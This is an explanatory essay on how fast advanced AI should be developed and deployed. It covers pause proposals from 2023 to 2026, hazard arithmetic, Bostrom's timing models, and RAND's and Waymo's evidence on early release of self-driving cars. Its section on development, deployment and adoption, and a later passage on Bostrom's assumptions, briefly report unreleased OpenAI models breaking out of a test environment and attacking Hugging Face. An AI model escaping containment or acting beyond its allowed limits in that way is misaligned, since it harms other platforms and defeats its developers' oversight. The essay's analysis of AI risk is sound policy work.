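# How fast should advanced AI be deployed? The costs of speed, delay, governance and human adjustment

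## What does it mean to pace advanced AI?

Pacing AI means deliberately controlling when companies build and release AI systems above a given capability, and when people widely adopt them. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models, called frontier models. Training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute". Few organisations have enough of it, so a government or a group of companies could conceivably set the pace.

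*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses "pacing" more narrowly, to cover only when companies in a given jurisdiction develop AIs above a specified capability. This leaves out release and use, which people can also speed up or slow down.

### Development, deployment and adoption

Development means building a more capable system, deployment means making it available for use, and adoption means its spread through workplaces and society.

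A company or a government can slow development, deployment or adoption while the other two continue. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such a pause need not affect products already on sale. A company slows only deployment when it holds back a finished model, say for six months of outside testing, while its researchers start on the next one. A hospital would slow only adoption if it barred its doctors from using a chatbot for diagnosis until the hospital had run its own trial. The developer would go on training models, and anyone else could buy the product.

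Development and adoption can change speed in opposite directions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, companies should shift compute and staff away from the riskiest work. Some of those resources would go to serving existing models to customers and building new applications, so adoption would speed up while part of development slowed down. A ban on new data centres, which the think tank opposes, would constrain both research and use.

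### Four things that move at different speeds

Most arguments about pace compare growth in AI capability with something that changes more slowly. Usually that is safety research, meaning the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. It can also be institutions, such as legislatures, regulators and courts, or what people know how to do with and without AI.

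Researchers roughly gauge AI capability by the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. That length has doubled about every seven months, according to figures that the Institute for Progress cites. Nobody has a comparable gauge for governance or human adjustment, though there are hints. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the best-known call for a pause, conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months. In six months at that rate, the tasks that models can complete become about 80 percent longer, so models would be considerably more capable by the time the measures were in place.

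Gaps between capability, safety research, institutions and skills cause harm because the four depend on each other. A system benefits people only if it is safe enough, the law allows it and somebody knows how to use it, so the slowest of the four delays the benefit. Whichever has run ahead also creates risks. When capability outruns safety research, companies operate models they cannot reliably control. When it outruns institutions, lawmakers act after the harm or legislate in a hurry, and the Institute for Progress fears a public backlash that ends in badly reasoned bans. When it outruns skills, workers lose jobs before they have learned new ones, and useful tools go unused.

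The other pairs matter too. A regulator may set a limit on a risk that scientists cannot yet measure. Safety researchers may invent a monitoring tool that few people are trained to operate. Retraining programmes may prepare people for jobs that employers or licensing boards have since redefined.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a simple economic model of the gap between capability and safety. Two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one, while a safety threshold advances at a fixed speed between those limits. There is a risk of disaster only when the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and that risk can grow with the distance. If safety moves at half the maximum speed of capability, a year of full-speed development from a level start puts capability ahead by six months' worth of progress. Safety then needs another year to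 catch up, even if both firms stop completely, and the risk continues throughout that year. When capability is below the threshold, waiting doesn't reduce the risk in this model and only forgoes profit, so development can also be too slow.

### Measuring the danger

Economists who write about pacing usually express danger as a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A catastrophe here means an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction or permanent loss of human control over AI.

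The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the arithmetic. A hazard of 0.01 a month, kept up for twelve months, accumulates to 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then

1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 percent. It comes out slightly below 12 because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. A second year at the same hazard takes the total to about 21 percent. The rate itself comes close to a live proposal: the AI Futures Project offers 1 percent a month per company as an example of a legal cap. These are judgements about a danger that nobody has measured, and the precision of the formula should not obscure that.

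Gan separates two sources of hazard, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, so a risky model has more chances to do harm in twelve months of use than in six. Step hazard comes from each advance to a more capable system, whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far developers go, not how long they take.

Slowing down can add risk if nothing else changes. When the same advance takes two years instead of one, the step hazard stays the same, but the state hazard lasts twice as long. A complete pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use remain as dangerous as before. The case for slowing down therefore depends on what people do with the extra time, above all on whether safety research lowers the hazard of the current model and of those that follow.

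### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 statement

The modern debate began with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check.

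The request covered development only. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute exempted other AI research and systems already on the market. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but conceded that the governance work would take longer than that. A pause long enough to complete that work might therefore give other countries time to catch up.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to a count given a year later in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). They included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its own newsletter that the pause never came. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work was "still charging ahead" after six months, though the letter had helped make it normal to voice deep fears about AI.

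Company leaders were more willing to endorse warnings about AI than to endorse a pause. Time reported that in May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. The statement did not mention speed. Researchers looked for a better trigger for pauses than a set date. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, ties pauses to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if such tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

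Reviewers found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Campaigners had meanwhile raised their demands. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The call has gathered more than 134,000 signatures.

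The companies returned to the subject because of AI that does AI research. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that its systems might be close to designing their own successors with little human help. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development so that society and safety research could keep up, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) attacked the idea, pointing out that three years after the first letter, humans were still around and American unemployment was 4.3 percent. That is a fair point against anyone who thought models slightly beyond GPT-4 would bring disaster by themselves, but it is much less relevant to systems that can build better systems, which did not exist in 2023.

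On 28 July 2026 employees of the frontier companies published their own statement, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They want the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argue that society may need to buy time, that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. Signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signers want mechanisms ready for later use and are not asking anyone to change speed now, a point many reactions missed.

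Published counts of the signatures differ because the list stayed open. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 on launch day. A copy of the statement's website from 29 July shows 1,171, and thezvi gave 1,224 the same day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 1,324 on 2 August, the latest exact count, so "more than 1,300" is right for early August. Fudenberg and Koh call the signers computer scientists, but "employees" is more accurate because the launch-day list also includes recruiters and sales staff. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of its 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous and 533 worked at Anthropic.

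The signers are a small share of the workforce. They make up about 10 percent of Anthropic, 3 percent of OpenAI and 2 percent of Google DeepMind, according to a tally quoted by thezvi that uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. Their seniority is better evidence of a shift than their number.

Critics objected for different reasons. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies extinction risk from AI, thought the wording played down the danger. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. The Institute for Progress found decent evidence that companies are getting closer to automating AI research, but thought the case for serious risk, and for pacing as the answer, rested more on qualitative argument. It also called the term "pacing" vague.

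### What "slow down" can mean

That last complaint is correct, and it matters in practice because people use "slow down" to mean at least four different things. An imagined company working at full speed would finish and release model A in 12 months and a stronger model B in 24. The table shows the month of each event, assuming that nothing else changes.

| Policy | Finish A | Release A | Finish B | Release B |
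|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Halt all development for six months, starting now | 18 | 18 | 30 | 30 |
| Postpone model B alone by six months | 12 | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| Develop at half the rate | 24 | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Wait six months before each release | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |

The halt and the wait before release look the same to customers, but during the wait the stronger model already exists, and for six months only staff can use it. Testers gain time, but the company has already incurred the step hazard of building the model, and rivals cannot see how far ahead the company is. Fudenberg and Koh find that such hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its competitor can respond.

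A halt avoids that problem but gives rivals who keep working six months to catch up. It may set the company back by less time than the table suggests, because the company's stock of chips can keep growing while it waits. If a lab's compute grows fourfold each year, as Gan assumes, research that once needed half of the lab's chips would need only an eighth of them after a year's wait, leaving the rest free for other work.

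Postponing only model B lets people get all the benefits of model A in the meantime, but it requires someone to know in advance which model is dangerous.

Working at half the rate causes the longest delay in the long run, because the delay keeps growing, from 12 months for model A to 24 for model B. A patient whose treatment depends on model B waits two extra years. In return, regulators, safety researchers and workers get twice as long to adjust to each level of capability, but any state hazard at that level also lasts twice as long.

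## What is lost while we wait?

Delay could harm many people besides the patient who waits two extra years for a treatment that depends on model B. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts about 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or roughly 62 million a year. He expects that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could find cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing. If he is right, many of the people who die during a delay would have lived if superintelligence had arrived sooner.

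Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, whereas opponents sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, a deadly risk that nobody needs to take. In Bostrom's analogy, the operation may kill the patient today, but without it the patient will probably die within months. Delaying it makes sense if a better surgeon is on the way, though the patient may die in the meantime. How long people alive today should wait depends on how fast safety improves, and has to be calculated separately.

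The comparison with surgery fits some people better than others. Bostrom puts average remaining life expectancy at about 40 years, so most people are unlike a heart patient with months left. He accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want superintelligence soon than the young and comfortable do. A patient can also refuse surgery, whereas a company that launches a dangerous system takes the risk on behalf of everyone.

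The number of lives lost to a delay depends on the share of deaths that the technology would prevent. Nobody knows that share, so the table uses three possible values, assuming that the benefits arrive late by exactly the length of the delay.

| Share of deaths that AI-based medicine would prevent | Cost of one month's delay | Cost of one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 52,000 deaths | 620,000 deaths |
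| 10 percent | 520,000 deaths | 6.2 million deaths |
| 50 percent | 2.6 million deaths | 31 million deaths |

Even the loss in the top row is very large. But preventing a death means postponing it, and the table counts a drug that gives a 90-year-old six more months the same as a vaccine that gives a child 70 more years. The share should also cover only what the delayed system would add to existing ones. If existing models can already help chemists find a drug, postponing the next model would not deprive patients of that drug.

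People also lose income during a delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects great benefits in medicine, science, poverty reduction and the quality of life. These benefits are among his reasons for rejecting a pause, although he wants AI companies to slow down. Where faster growth reaches poor households, it pays for food, clean water and medicine, so, as with disease, people go without help each year that it is delayed. The size of that loss depends on how much AI adds to growth and whether poor households share in it.

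### Astronomical waste

The largest estimate of what is lost through delay comes from Bostrom (2003), who asked in *Astronomical Waste* what humanity gives up by settling the surrounding galaxies later than it could.

The estimate starts from the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains ours. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Assuming that each person lives for about a century, every century of delay forfeits 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be around 10²⁹ lives a second.

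On these numbers, bringing the settlement of space forward by a single second would do more good than almost anything else a person could do. However, extinction would forfeit the same lives for every second of the future, while a delay forfeits them only while it lasts. Suppose that a settled universe would produce value at a steady rate for T years. A delay of d years loses d years' worth of that value. Lowering the risk of extinction by p gains, on average, p × T years' worth. The loss and the gain are equal when

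d = p × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If we assume a future of one billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years, in line with Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years". A one-year delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by at least one part in a billion.

The number of lives per second does not appear in the equation because it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally. This is why the argument can start from an enormous loss from delay and still conclude that it is small compared with the loss from extinction. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out that writers today usually use the phrase "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from extinction. That is nearly the reverse of what the paper's subtitle, "The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development", describes.

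Bostrom concludes that people should minimise the risk of extinction, and waiting is only one possible way to do that. A year's delay could leave humanity exposed to nuclear war or engineered pandemics that a well-made superintelligence would have prevented. If this adds more than one part in a billion to the risk, the same equation favours speed. So anyone who accepts the argument can stop counting lives lost per second and ask only whether a given delay raises or lowers the total risk.

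The equation also gives a year in the far future the same weight as this one. Bostrom says the argument still holds with some discounting of the future, but not with much. At a constant discount rate of 1 percent a year, an endless future is worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years. One percentage point of safety then justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million.

The result depends most on whose lives count. The calculation takes an impersonal view, which judges a choice by its effects on everyone who will or could exist. A strict person-affecting view considers only people who already exist. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty, hunger and disease. If people alive today also have some chance of living long enough to benefit from very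 advanced technology, speed becomes important, because delay means that more of them die before it arrives.

The 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work, so Bostrom has not reversed his position between the two papers. Readers who cite one paper to support speed or the other to support caution are mostly choosing between moral views, and more facts about AI would not settle that choice.

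### Self-driving cars: release early or wait?

Nobody can yet check these arguments against experience. Self-driving cars present the same choice on a smaller scale, and they now have a record on the road.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, compared rules for when to allow self-driving cars on the road. One rule allowed them once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver. Stricter rules required them to be 75 or 90 percent safer. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any conditions the researchers tried. At best the death tolls were similar, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional American deaths. Early release also led to fewer deaths over the first 15 years in nearly all conditions, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save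 "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

The researchers ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them in detail.

| | Release when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First sale to consumers | 2020 | 2040 |
| Self-driving cars cover 80 percent of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

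Simple arithmetic explains the gap. The number of lives self-driving cars save in a year is roughly the number of road deaths, times the share of miles the cars drive, times how much safer they are. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 10 percent of the miles would save about 370 lives a year. Cars that are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of the miles would save more than 26,000. How soon good cars become common matters much more than the modest safety margin of the first cars, which are few.

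In the early-release scenario, the cars reach 90 percent by 2035, five years before the stricter rule lets anyone buy one. They improve that quickly because developers learn from every mile driven. The result depends most on this assumption. If developers could perfect the cars just as quickly with small test fleets, early release would lose most of its advantage, though Kalra and Groves thought this implausible. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Users supply those numbers, along with the growth in traffic, the safety of ordinary cars and how easily owners can upgrade the new ones.

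Kalra also warned that one bad crash might cause a backlash that stops the whole industry, possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between "slightly better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND discloses that her husband was co-founder and president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, and says this did not influence the report.

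The car in the first scenario did not go on sale in 2020, but that year Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. It later expanded to other cities, and through June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, the reduction is 95 percent. Judged by injury crashes, Waymo would meet RAND's 75 percent threshold but not its 90 percent one.

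These are the company's own comparisons, and they involve some judgement. The human figures come from police reports, which miss about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo scales them up. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be roughly three-quarters. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, supports the overall picture. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81 percent in injury crashes and 68 percent in all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The second figure varied by city. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars crashed 4 percent more often than people.

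Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that Waymo's past record may not describe its present cars, because the software and the vehicles keep changing.

### The freeway pause

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have had safety problems. The company began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025. By the following May, its cars had driven into construction zones, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported the recall that followed in June. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

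The fault also recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In another case, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard", and Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says these incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

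Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of November the company was still working on a permanent fix. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand, and engineers had finished its software fix before the recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also reports that federal investigators are looking into cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after Waymo installed an update meant to prevent it.

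The record of self-driving cars on city streets supports the case for early release. Human drivers with the benchmark crash rate would have had about 840 more injury crashes over the same miles. But the freeway and school-bus problems count against the assumption that the cars reliably improve as they drive, because the cars repeated both faults after engineers thought they had fixed them. The cars also run much the same software, so one error can affect a whole fleet at once, which does not happen with human drivers.

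California banned Waymo only from freeways, where its service had gone wrong. Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. Some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway now make the same trips in cars that people drive. Waymo has published no comparison with human drivers on freeways, so no one knows whether the ban prevents or causes deaths.

Delay does little harm while a technology is used on a small scale. Waymo estimated that its cars prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days when they were driving about four million miles a week. At that rate, keeping the fleet off the road for a year would have meant about 46 more such crashes. RAND's estimate of hundreds of thousands of deaths from delay depends on self-driving cars being in use across the country.

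The case for early release applies only partly to advanced AI. A car crash harms a few people, investigators study it, and the company changes the software. Developers can learn from a chatbot's bad medical advice in much the same way. But they could not learn from a catastrophe that ended human control, and no regulator could order a recall afterwards. The RAND result is therefore a good argument for early release, except for systems that might fail in ways people could not survive or correct.

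### Does a year's delay in AI cost a year of benefits?

Self-driving cars have also spread slowly, which shows that a technology can work well and still reach few people for years. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo. Over the period that IIHS studied, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 0.02 percent as many miles as human drivers did in the same places.

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level general ability would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive clinical trials and then more time to reach patients worldwide. Yet in his main calculations, mortality falls as soon as people successfully launch superintelligence. These positions are consistent only if superintelligence would get treatments through trials and factories much faster than anyone can now.

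A delay in AI often does harm even when drug trials are slow. Suppose that AI designs a drug in year 1, trials take six years, and manufacturing and distribution take three. Patients get the drug in year 10. If the AI arrives a year later, they get it in year 11. The slow stages postpone the harm from the delay by nine years, but they don't reduce the number of people harmed.

The delay does less harm when something other than AI determines when patients get treatment. If the clinics that must give the drug will not be ready until year 12, designing it a year later harms nobody. A queue for trials can have the same effect. If hospitals can test 100 drugs a year and 500 candidates are already waiting, a year without new candidates leaves the hospitals just as busy. Patients lose out only if the missing candidates were better than the ones researchers test in their place. A government could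 also use the year to fund more trial centres, and some treatments would then arrive earlier than they would have without the delay.

The usual reply is that AI will speed up the slow stages as well. It might pick candidates that are less likely to fail, find suitable volunteers sooner, or design factories and the robots to build them. Suppose a trial has four years left when such an AI arrives and doubles the speed of the remaining work. The trial then ends after two years. If the AI arrives a year later, the researchers do one year's work at the old speed and the other three years' work in a year and a half, so they finish after two and a half years and patients wait six months longer.

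In general, if AI makes the remaining work k times faster, each year's delay in AI postpones the result by

1 − 1/k years.

If AI does not speed up the trial (k = 1), delaying AI does not set the trial back. If AI makes the trial ten times faster (k = 10), a year's delay in AI sets the trial back by about eleven months. The reply therefore strengthens the case for speed, because waiting for AI loses more time the better it is at removing bottlenecks.

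Some stages of medical research will be hard to speed up, even with AI. To learn whether a treatment prevents dementia over ten years, researchers have to follow patients for ten years, unless they find an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the outcome. AI may help find one, but regulators would still have to accept it as evidence, and approval has its own delays.

Economists who disagree about how much AI will raise growth mostly disagree about whether bottlenecks will limit its effect. Some expect little growth because they think physical work, slow institutions and tasks that need people will hold the economy back, however capable the software becomes. Others expect much more because they think AI will automate research and eventually most other work, including building more machines. Their forecasts differ enough that the effect of a year's delay on living standards could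 be small or large, depending on who is right.

Suppose an economy would grow by 2 percent a year without advanced AI, and that AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year in a cautious case and 10 in an explosive case. Neither number is a forecast. If the boost starts a year late, then for as long as it lasts, incomes stay below what they would have been by about 0.1 percent in the cautious case and about 9 percent in the explosive case.

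In the cautious case, a poor household would take about 33 years to double its income, and a year's delay in AI would add 17 days. In the explosive case, doubling would take about six years, and the same delay would add ten months. Both calculations assume that the household's income grows as fast as the economy. If the owners of AI systems keep most of the gains, the household may wait far longer, no matter when AI arrives.

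## How long would people alive today gain by waiting?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom weighs the deaths during a delay against the lives that extra safety research might save, and calculates which launch date would give people alive today the longest lives on average. Because he takes the person-affecting view, he leaves out the losses described in "Astronomical Waste". He treats the launch as a single event, although he accepts that companies might introduce superintelligence gradually.

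### Now or never

In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, people either launch superintelligence today or never build it. He assumes they would have 40 years left on average without it, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He also assumes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a 0.05 to 0.08 percent chance of dying in any given year. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 more years on average.

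Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. At a risk of 90 percent, for example, the average is 140 years, even though nine times out of ten everybody dies on launch day.

The limit falls if medicine achieves less. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people already have, launching would raise life expectancy only at risks below 33 percent.

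### When to launch

People can also wait for safety research to lower the risk. Call the yearly death rate m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one, and suppose that the risk p of a fatal launch falls at a rate s. A short further delay then has three effects, expressed here per year of delay:

- People live through the extra year, which is a gain of 1 year.
- The risk falls by s × p. A successful launch is worth 1/m1 years of life, so this gains s × p / m1 years.
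- A share m0 of people die while waiting. Each of them loses a chance of 1 − p of living another 1/m1 years, so the loss is m0 × (1 − p) / m1 years.

Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss. Multiplying everything by m1 gives m1 + s × p = m0 × (1 − p), and therefore

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + s).

People should launch when the risk falls to this level, or immediately if it is already lower. If safety never improves, s is zero and the formula again gives 97 percent.

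Suppose that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year. With 40 years of life expectancy before the launch and 1,400 after it, m0 is 0.025 and m1 is about 0.0007. The risk at which to launch is then 0.0243 / 0.125, or about 19 percent, and the wait is

(1 / 0.1) × ln(0.5 / 0.194) ≈ 9.5 years.

Appendix A of the paper contains the same rule, solved for time. Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years for this case because he assumes the risk falls by exactly 10 percent each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.105.

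During those nine and a half years, about 21 percent of the people alive at the start die of ordinary causes. The rest face a 19 percent risk at launch. Each person therefore has a 64 percent chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50 percent with a launch today, and life expectancy rises from 700 years to about 900.

The next table shows how the wait changes with the speed of safety progress. The waits are Bostrom's, and the second column follows from the formula.

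| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing risk both favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, a year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk while 2.5 percent of people die. If it falls by 90 percent a year, most of the risk is gone within two years, and waiting longer gains little. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest wait the formula gives is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by roughly 8 percent a year. But people face a 50 percent risk at launch if progress is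 very slow, compared with 1 percent if it is very fast.

### Which numbers matter

The death rate of 2.5 percent a year is the weakest number in the example. Bostrom gets it from the 40 years that people have left, assuming the same risk of death every year, but most people die old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76 percent a year in a world of 8.2 billion people. With that death rate, the formula gives a launch at a risk of about 6 percent, and the wait in the example grows from nine and a half years to almost 21. The best date lies between the two, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But fewer people would die waiting in the first decade than Bostrom's tables imply, and most of his launches happen in that decade.

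The figure of 1,400 years matters less than it seems to. When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, one reader objected that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would have made an immediate launch best in nearly every case. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point, and that his fuller models do not behave that way. Even in the simple formula, the wait in the example would fall only from 9.5 years to 9.2 if people lived forever after a successful launch. This is because a longer potential life makes death a greater loss whether it comes before the launch or in a failed one.

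It matters much more whether superintelligence cures ageing at all. If it added only 20 years of life, the best wait in the example would be about 20 years.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

The figures so far count distant years of life in full, but Bostrom also tries discounting them at 3 percent a year. An expected 1,400 years of life is then worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. Superintelligence then offers people less than twice what they already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the now-or-never limit falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure depends on people caring about the 30th century as much as about next year.

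Life after the launch might also be better, which is a reason to hurry, but this effect is limited. If the risk of failure starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, then with the same discount rate, it would be worth waiting about three and a half years even if life after the launch were infinitely good, because people would lose that life if the launch failed.

Better lives after the launch can also reverse the effect of impatience on the wait. If life is equally good before and after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

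Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. Bostrom represents this caution with a curve from health economics on which doubling a person's remaining life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet if the chance of dying were below 40 percent, which still seems remarkably bold. The curve comes from research on ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it describes how people feel about risking their lives for extra centuries.

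Adding these assumptions one at a time gives the following results, for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Longer life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life twice as good after launch | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And caution about gambles | 8.4 years | 21% |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the picture. That is true of the launch dates, but the cautious planner in the last row still launches with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

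### Build quickly, then pause

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have built a system they could launch, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow again later, as researchers run out of easy problems.

In one of his scenarios, such a system exists today. The risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent a year for the next year, at 5 percent a year for five years and at 2 percent a year after that. A starting risk of 50 percent would drop to about 35 percent after four months and 26 percent after 16 months, but would still be 20 percent after more than six years. The best time to launch is after 16 months, even with the risk at 26 percent, because progress then slows and further waiting would reduce the risk too little.

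Speeding up the work before the pause can also be worthwhile, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that developers need ten years to build the system and that the risk falls by 5 percent a year during that time. After the ten years and a 16-month pause, people would launch at a risk of about 16 percent. By Bostrom's calculations, they would do better to skip the ten years if they could, pause for the same 16 months and launch at a risk of 26 percent. They would accept ten percentage points of extra risk to get the benefits a decade sooner.

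The slogan depends on the burst of safety progress at the end, which Bostrom considers plausible but has not measured. He also assumes that developers who hurry get as large a burst as those who go slowly, and that a finished system does no harm before its launch. OpenAI's unreleased models have attacked another company's platform, so that last assumption is doubtful even for systems well short of superintelligence.

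The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. Systems slightly weaker than superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start wars, which would be a reason to launch sooner, but they might also help doctors slow ageing, which would be a reason to wait. If the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as the system existed, the best pause in the first scenario would grow from 16 months to more than six years, or to about 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. Bostrom thinks the danger is more likely to rise than fall.

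Several LessWrong readers complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence, although it could greatly change the answer. Some also asked about cryonics, or freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that few people have signed up for cryonics and that longevity medicine has advanced slowly.

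### Letting tests decide

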